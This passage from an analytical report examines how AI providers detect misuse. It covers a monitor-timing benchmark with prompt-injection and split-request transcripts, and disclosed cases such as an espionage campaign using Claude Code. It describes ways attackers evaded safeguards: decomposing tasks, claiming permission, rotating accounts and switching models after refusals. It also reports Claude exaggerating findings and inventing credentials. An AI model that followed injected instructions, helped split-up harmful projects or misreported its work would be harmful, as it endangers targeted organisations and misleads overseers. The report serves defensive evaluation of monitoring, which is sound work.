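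Wrongful suspensions can happen in batches. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records an incident on 5 June in which OpenAI restored access to users it had wrongly suspended. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, rvarella complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to treat every failed appeal as proof of misuse.

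Banned users don't necessarily lose all their work, because Anthropic lets them log in to export their data, although it may restrict what they can export after some violations. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity. If it did this to a careers office, none of the advisers could use the organisation's account, even if their own accounts were in good standing.

### When the flag comes

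A correct flag may still come too late to prevent harm. AUC doesn't account for timing if researchers calculate it from the highest score anywhere in a conversation, so a monitor that flags a theft before it happens gets the same credit as one that flags it afterwards.

Pramod and colleagues designed their October 2026 benchmark to measure timing. It has about 6,200 simulated transcripts of an AI agent. In some, a user splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking requests. In others, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool, such as in an email it opens (prompt injection). The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts and ones in which the agent refuses.

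Each harmful transcript has a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the action that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14, when the agent has only drafted a document, gets no credit, and neither does one at message 71.

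The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and generally allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The table shows results on split-up requests for four configurations that used Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The "best threshold" is the one that gave the highest timing score in the test. The last three columns give results at a threshold the researchers set beforehand on separate harmless transcripts.

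| What the monitor does | AUC | In window, best threshold | In window | Too early | Too late or never |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads one message, judges the agent's action | 0.90 | 33% | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the overall intention | 0.96 | 17% | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 43% | 21% | 74% | 5% |
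| Picks out suspicious quotations, then judges those | 0.95 | 50% | 38% | 52% | 10% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Across all the models tested, even the best configuration and threshold placed the first flag inside the window in at most 56% of these transcripts.

Most of the badly timed flags were early, and many of the early ones were reasonable. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which the benchmark doesn't count as harmful until the agent commits to using it. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the benchmark's label was late. Only one had no harmful content before it.

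The scoring rule also penalises the second monitor in the table for flagging a user's request one message before the agent commits to it, though a provider would have little reason to object to a warning that early. Moving those flags to the agent's next message would raise the monitor's best timing score from 17% to 41%.

Warnings that come much earlier are harder to use. A reviewer who sees only the draft can't rule out that an innocent person wrote it, perhaps for staff training. The flag may justify monitoring the account, but there isn't yet evidence to suspend it.

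The two monitoring methods differed most on prompt injection. The monitor that judged the overall intention had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the one that judged the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985 and put its first flag inside the window 95% of the time. In the harmless transcripts for this test, the agent ignored the injected instruction, but the instruction was still there, so a monitor that judges the conversation's content is given a harmful instruction in both groups. On split-up requests, judging actions lowered AUC by less than 0.01, so a provider that faces both threats has good reason to judge actions.

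Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged many transcripts in which the agent refused to do harm. The researchers made these transcripts by copying harmful ones up to the first harmful step and having the agent refuse there. On most models, the action-judging monitors flagged 28–48% of them, because they had reacted to something earlier. The monitor that judged the overall intention often treated the refusal itself as evidence of harm. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the provider's aim. The agent's refusal would have prevented the harm without a flag, but the user had still been asking for help with a harmful project.

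One model wrote all the agent's messages and invented the results of its actions. For split-up requests, language models decided where each window started. When a second model checked 40 transcripts, it chose exactly the same starting point in 27. The timing scores are therefore better for comparing monitors than for predicting how any of them would perform on real traffic.

Allowing a 10% false alarm rate is also far too high when misuse is rare, since the provider with a million accounts would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them. When the researchers tried a limit of 2%, five of the six main results with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. Even the strictest threshold flagged more than 2% of harmless transcripts, because the monitors had given so many of them their highest scores.

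### Judging a published result

A reader can check four things before relying on a monitor's published accuracy:

1. **Class balance.** Find the share of harmful cases in the test and recalculate precision for a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict harmful behaviour, calculates precision for a base rate of 8% and asks for at least 70%, along with a recall of at least 75%. None of its monitors met both targets. One with exactly 70% precision at that base rate would have about 0.3% if one case in 10,000 were harmful.

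2. **Difficult innocent cases.** Check whether the harmless group includes people whose work resembles misuse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.879. With a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of difficult ones. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. On CSTM-Bench, too, difficult innocent scenarios caused most of the false alarms.

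3. **Unit of counting.** Find out whether the rates refer to messages, conversations or accounts, and how long the histories were. The same question applies to enforcement figures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content. Its totals can't be read as numbers of suspended users.

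4. **Timing.** Check whether the first flag came early enough to prevent harm but late enough for a reviewer to have something to go on. Then find out when the researchers chose the threshold. In Pramod and colleagues' tests on split-up requests, choosing it with hindsight raised the timing score by about 12 percentage points on average, an advantage no provider has with live traffic.

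## What disclosed misuse cases show about detection

AI companies publish case studies of misuse they have stopped. These case studies offer a rough test of the methods described so far. The first case in the table comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the next four come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The last two come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025).

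| Case | What first raised suspicion | How long it had run | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Sustained activity | Not given | Accounts, over time |
| Virus research | One blocked request | Not given | A prompt, then a group of accounts |
| Purchasing for Russian customers | Not given | Not given | One account |
| Dating apps | Not given | At least two weeks | A group of accounts |
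| Radio propaganda | An outside tip | Not given | Outside evidence, then one account |
| Employment fraud, February 2025 | Not given | Not given | Dozens of accounts |
| Employment fraud, June 2025 | Not given | Not given | Accounts with different roles |

The last column is partly interpretation, because the companies seldom say which evidence settled a case. They also seldom say when the activity began, so outsiders can't calculate how long misuse usually continues before a provider notices it.

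### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

The attackers' software divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers lied about who they were. Anthropic writes that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't say whether the trigger was the volume of requests, their content or the range of targets.

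The volume of requests alone would be weak evidence of misuse. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, at times handling several requests per second, but a real security firm's automated tools could produce similar traffic. The list of targets seems to be stronger evidence, since few testers would have permission to test about 30 major organisations in several countries at once. A monitor could compile that list only by combining sessions.

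Anthropic could examine Claude's work as well as the requests, but Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. A monitor like Magnet, which counts what a user has received, might have counted those login details as successes. This would make the harm more difficult to measure, though it would hardly matter for identifying an attacker.

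The first flag led to an investigation but didn't settle the case. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude.

### Four cases from 2026

A single prompt was enough to start one investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated out of concern about this arrangement, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

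The request led investigators to a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The investigation established how the scientists got access, but not what they intended. Similar research can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm.

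In the purchasing case, a user who claimed to be a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents. Each of these requests looked like ordinary purchasing work. But the same account contained briefings to the user's director that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. A monitor that judged each request separately might have caught the briefings but would have had little reason to connect them with the other requests.

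A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users during two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. Reading even a whole conversation would not have revealed the deception or the charges, and the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service.

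The incoming messages didn't show the studio's purpose either, because its victims wrote them. Better evidence came from the developers' documentation, which revealed features designed to mislead app store reviewers. Connecting the chats to the business behind them required evidence from several accounts and from the apps.

A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to the account behind the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user was producing daily material for a local radio station, and most of it looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the station.

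The account itself contained plenty of evidence, including employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". So Anthropic had much of the information it needed, but its own systems had not identified the account.

In other cases, a single account was a poor unit for judging what a user was doing. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of apparent freelancers in Russia who were developing software for armed drones, but eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. In another case, an attacker worked for a month through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the accounts' histories mixed the attacker's harmful requests with the customers' own.

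### The employment fraud and other OpenAI cases

OpenAI's two employment cases are the real-world counterpart of the careers adviser and the fraudster. OpenAI says the February scheme's deceptive practices, including invented referees and excuses for avoiding video calls, were all designed to support one another. That combination is much harder to explain innocently than many cover letters.

Neither report mentions contradictory work histories, and OpenAI says that by June the fraudsters were using scripts to generate "consistent work histories". If this means an applicant's history stayed the same from one letter to the next, a monitor that looked for contradictions would have missed the fraud. But automation also gave OpenAI more evidence to find, including detailed instructions for producing résumés in bulk. OpenAI concluded that using AI throughout the process probably made the fraudsters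 more efficient but also increased their exposure.

OpenAI recognised both schemes partly because they resembled activity that other organisations had described publicly. It says it saw only a small portion of the activity in the February case, and it could not independently assess whether the June campaigns succeeded.

Outside evidence helped in other cases too. It can link an account to a crime without anyone having to infer the user's purpose from prompts. A lead from Meta pointed OpenAI to a group of accounts that may have belonged to a scam operation in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing emails. In a malware case, OpenAI (2025) saw the people behind the accounts posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

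Detection in a February 2026 case relied more on combining requests. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that a small set of accounts, probably from China, asked about face-swapping software, online forums, the locations of federal buildings and people in the United States. These questions are more suspicious together than separately, because each has many innocent explanations.

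Many operators also described their projects in routine paperwork. The users behind one influence operation in the June 2025 report had ChatGPT write a performance review explaining how they ran it, and the activity OpenAI found on social media closely matched the review. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes work reports that revealed another operation's security precautions.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian operation in Latin America that used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign material.

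Some of that material came from local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). If those researchers had used an assistant themselves, their prompts would have shown an honest purpose, and only the operators' accounts could have revealed what the research was for.

### Why the reports cannot give recall

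Such paperwork may appear so often in the reports because it makes a case easier to detect and prove. An operator who never describes the project to an assistant is less likely to be caught, and a company may hesitate to publish a case it can't explain. The reports are therefore poor evidence of how often misusers reveal their purpose.

Disclosed cases also can't show what share of misuse providers catch. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. The published cases could look the same whether 50 networks had been active, making 40 a recall of 80%, or 4,000 had, making it 1%.

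The published cases are also not a random sample of those a provider caught. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel activity it has identified, and says they "aren't typical misuse". A company might catch a thousand simple scams for each elaborate operation it describes.

Outside tips reveal some of what providers miss. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its September report after such tips: the radio case and one in Kenya, where the tip came from OpenAI. It found the other seven through its own detection and investigations. The share of all operations that Anthropic finds by itself may be lower than seven in nine, because outsiders miss some too.

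A provider could better estimate its recall by checking how many outside tips concern operations it has already found. If outsiders report 20 operations and the provider already knows about 12, its recall would be about 60%, as long as the operations outsiders notice are no easier for the provider to find than the rest. Anthropic's report doesn't give such a count.

Case studies can't give precision either, since they leave out the accounts that investigators checked and cleared. One partial exception comes from Anthropic, which searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

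### Logs from attackers' own machines

A sample that no provider's monitor selected is therefore valuable. In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos published a study of logs that AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, had left on suspected attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

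The study describes about ten cases involving malicious software, fraud and security testing. Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't say how many logs it contains or what share of them the published cases represent. One case draws on 64 sessions, while another has instruction files, software and results but no conversations.

Talos found that claiming to have permission was often enough to get a model's help. This supports the view that stated purposes are weak evidence, but it doesn't show whether providers' monitoring caught the misuse, because Talos doesn't report whether a provider later flagged or banned the accounts. GTG-1002 also got help from Claude before Anthropic detected it, so a log copied from one of its machines in the first few days would have looked much like the logs Talos examined.

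The logs can show things that no single provider sees, such as other software on the machine or work that moved between models. In one case, a model refused to help an attacker and another model completed the task. The first provider's record would have ended with the refusal, which the provider might have taken for a success.

Even with this extra evidence, Talos could not always determine what people were doing. Some users may have been testing a client's security, or may have invented the client to get the model's help. In the case with 64 sessions, the user kept test spreadsheets and supplied a report in a security company's name, which suggests real consulting work. But the user also attacked a server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target.

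Talos's sample has its own selection bias, because people who leave their logs exposed are probably less careful than other attackers. They also used coding tools that store logs on the user's machine, so an employment fraudster who writes letters in a web browser would be unlikely to appear. The study can show that certain kinds of misuse happen and how models responded, but not how common that misuse is.

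Providers could get a rough recall figure for careless attackers who use coding tools by checking how many of the people in Talos's sample they had already caught. Recall for careful attackers is presumably lower, and both Talos's sample and the providers' reports probably leave them out.

### How the cases compare with laboratory tests

Splitting a project into parts makes it harder to detect, both in the disclosed cases and in tests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. The guard models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* also had trouble detecting pieces of harmful tasks. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the smaller requests, so the size of the effect can't be compared.

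The dating-app case involved far more activity than the research tests. No attack in CSTM-Bench has more than 40 messages, and Brown and colleagues simulated users with up to 400 earlier prompts. In the dating-app case, the people Claude invented accounted for about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. A buffer of 30 or 50 messages would have held almost none of that traffic, but it might have been enough, because the same pattern recurred in thousands of conversations.

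Researchers usually design laboratory tests as if each person had one account, but in one disclosed case, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce false news. A monitor that does well on a test of long histories could still receive only a small part of the activity in such an operation.

Monitors also get much less help in tests than in real use. A test typically ends with the monitor's verdict, but a provider can spend days investigating a flag, search public records and ask other companies what they know. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so outside evidence may be essential. A monitor that makes many mistakes can still be useful if investigators have time to check its flags.

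The evidence on timing also differs. Pramod and colleagues' monitors often first flagged a split-up project too early, but several disclosed cases ended too late. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations. A group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, after using Claude to help write its guidance software. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and banning the account did not affect the finished system.

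Part of this difference may come from which cases providers publish. When a provider blocks a project after the first few requests, it may have little to report and no proof that the project was harmful. Anthropic does report some early successes, including a commercial surveillance platform that it stopped at the pilot stage.
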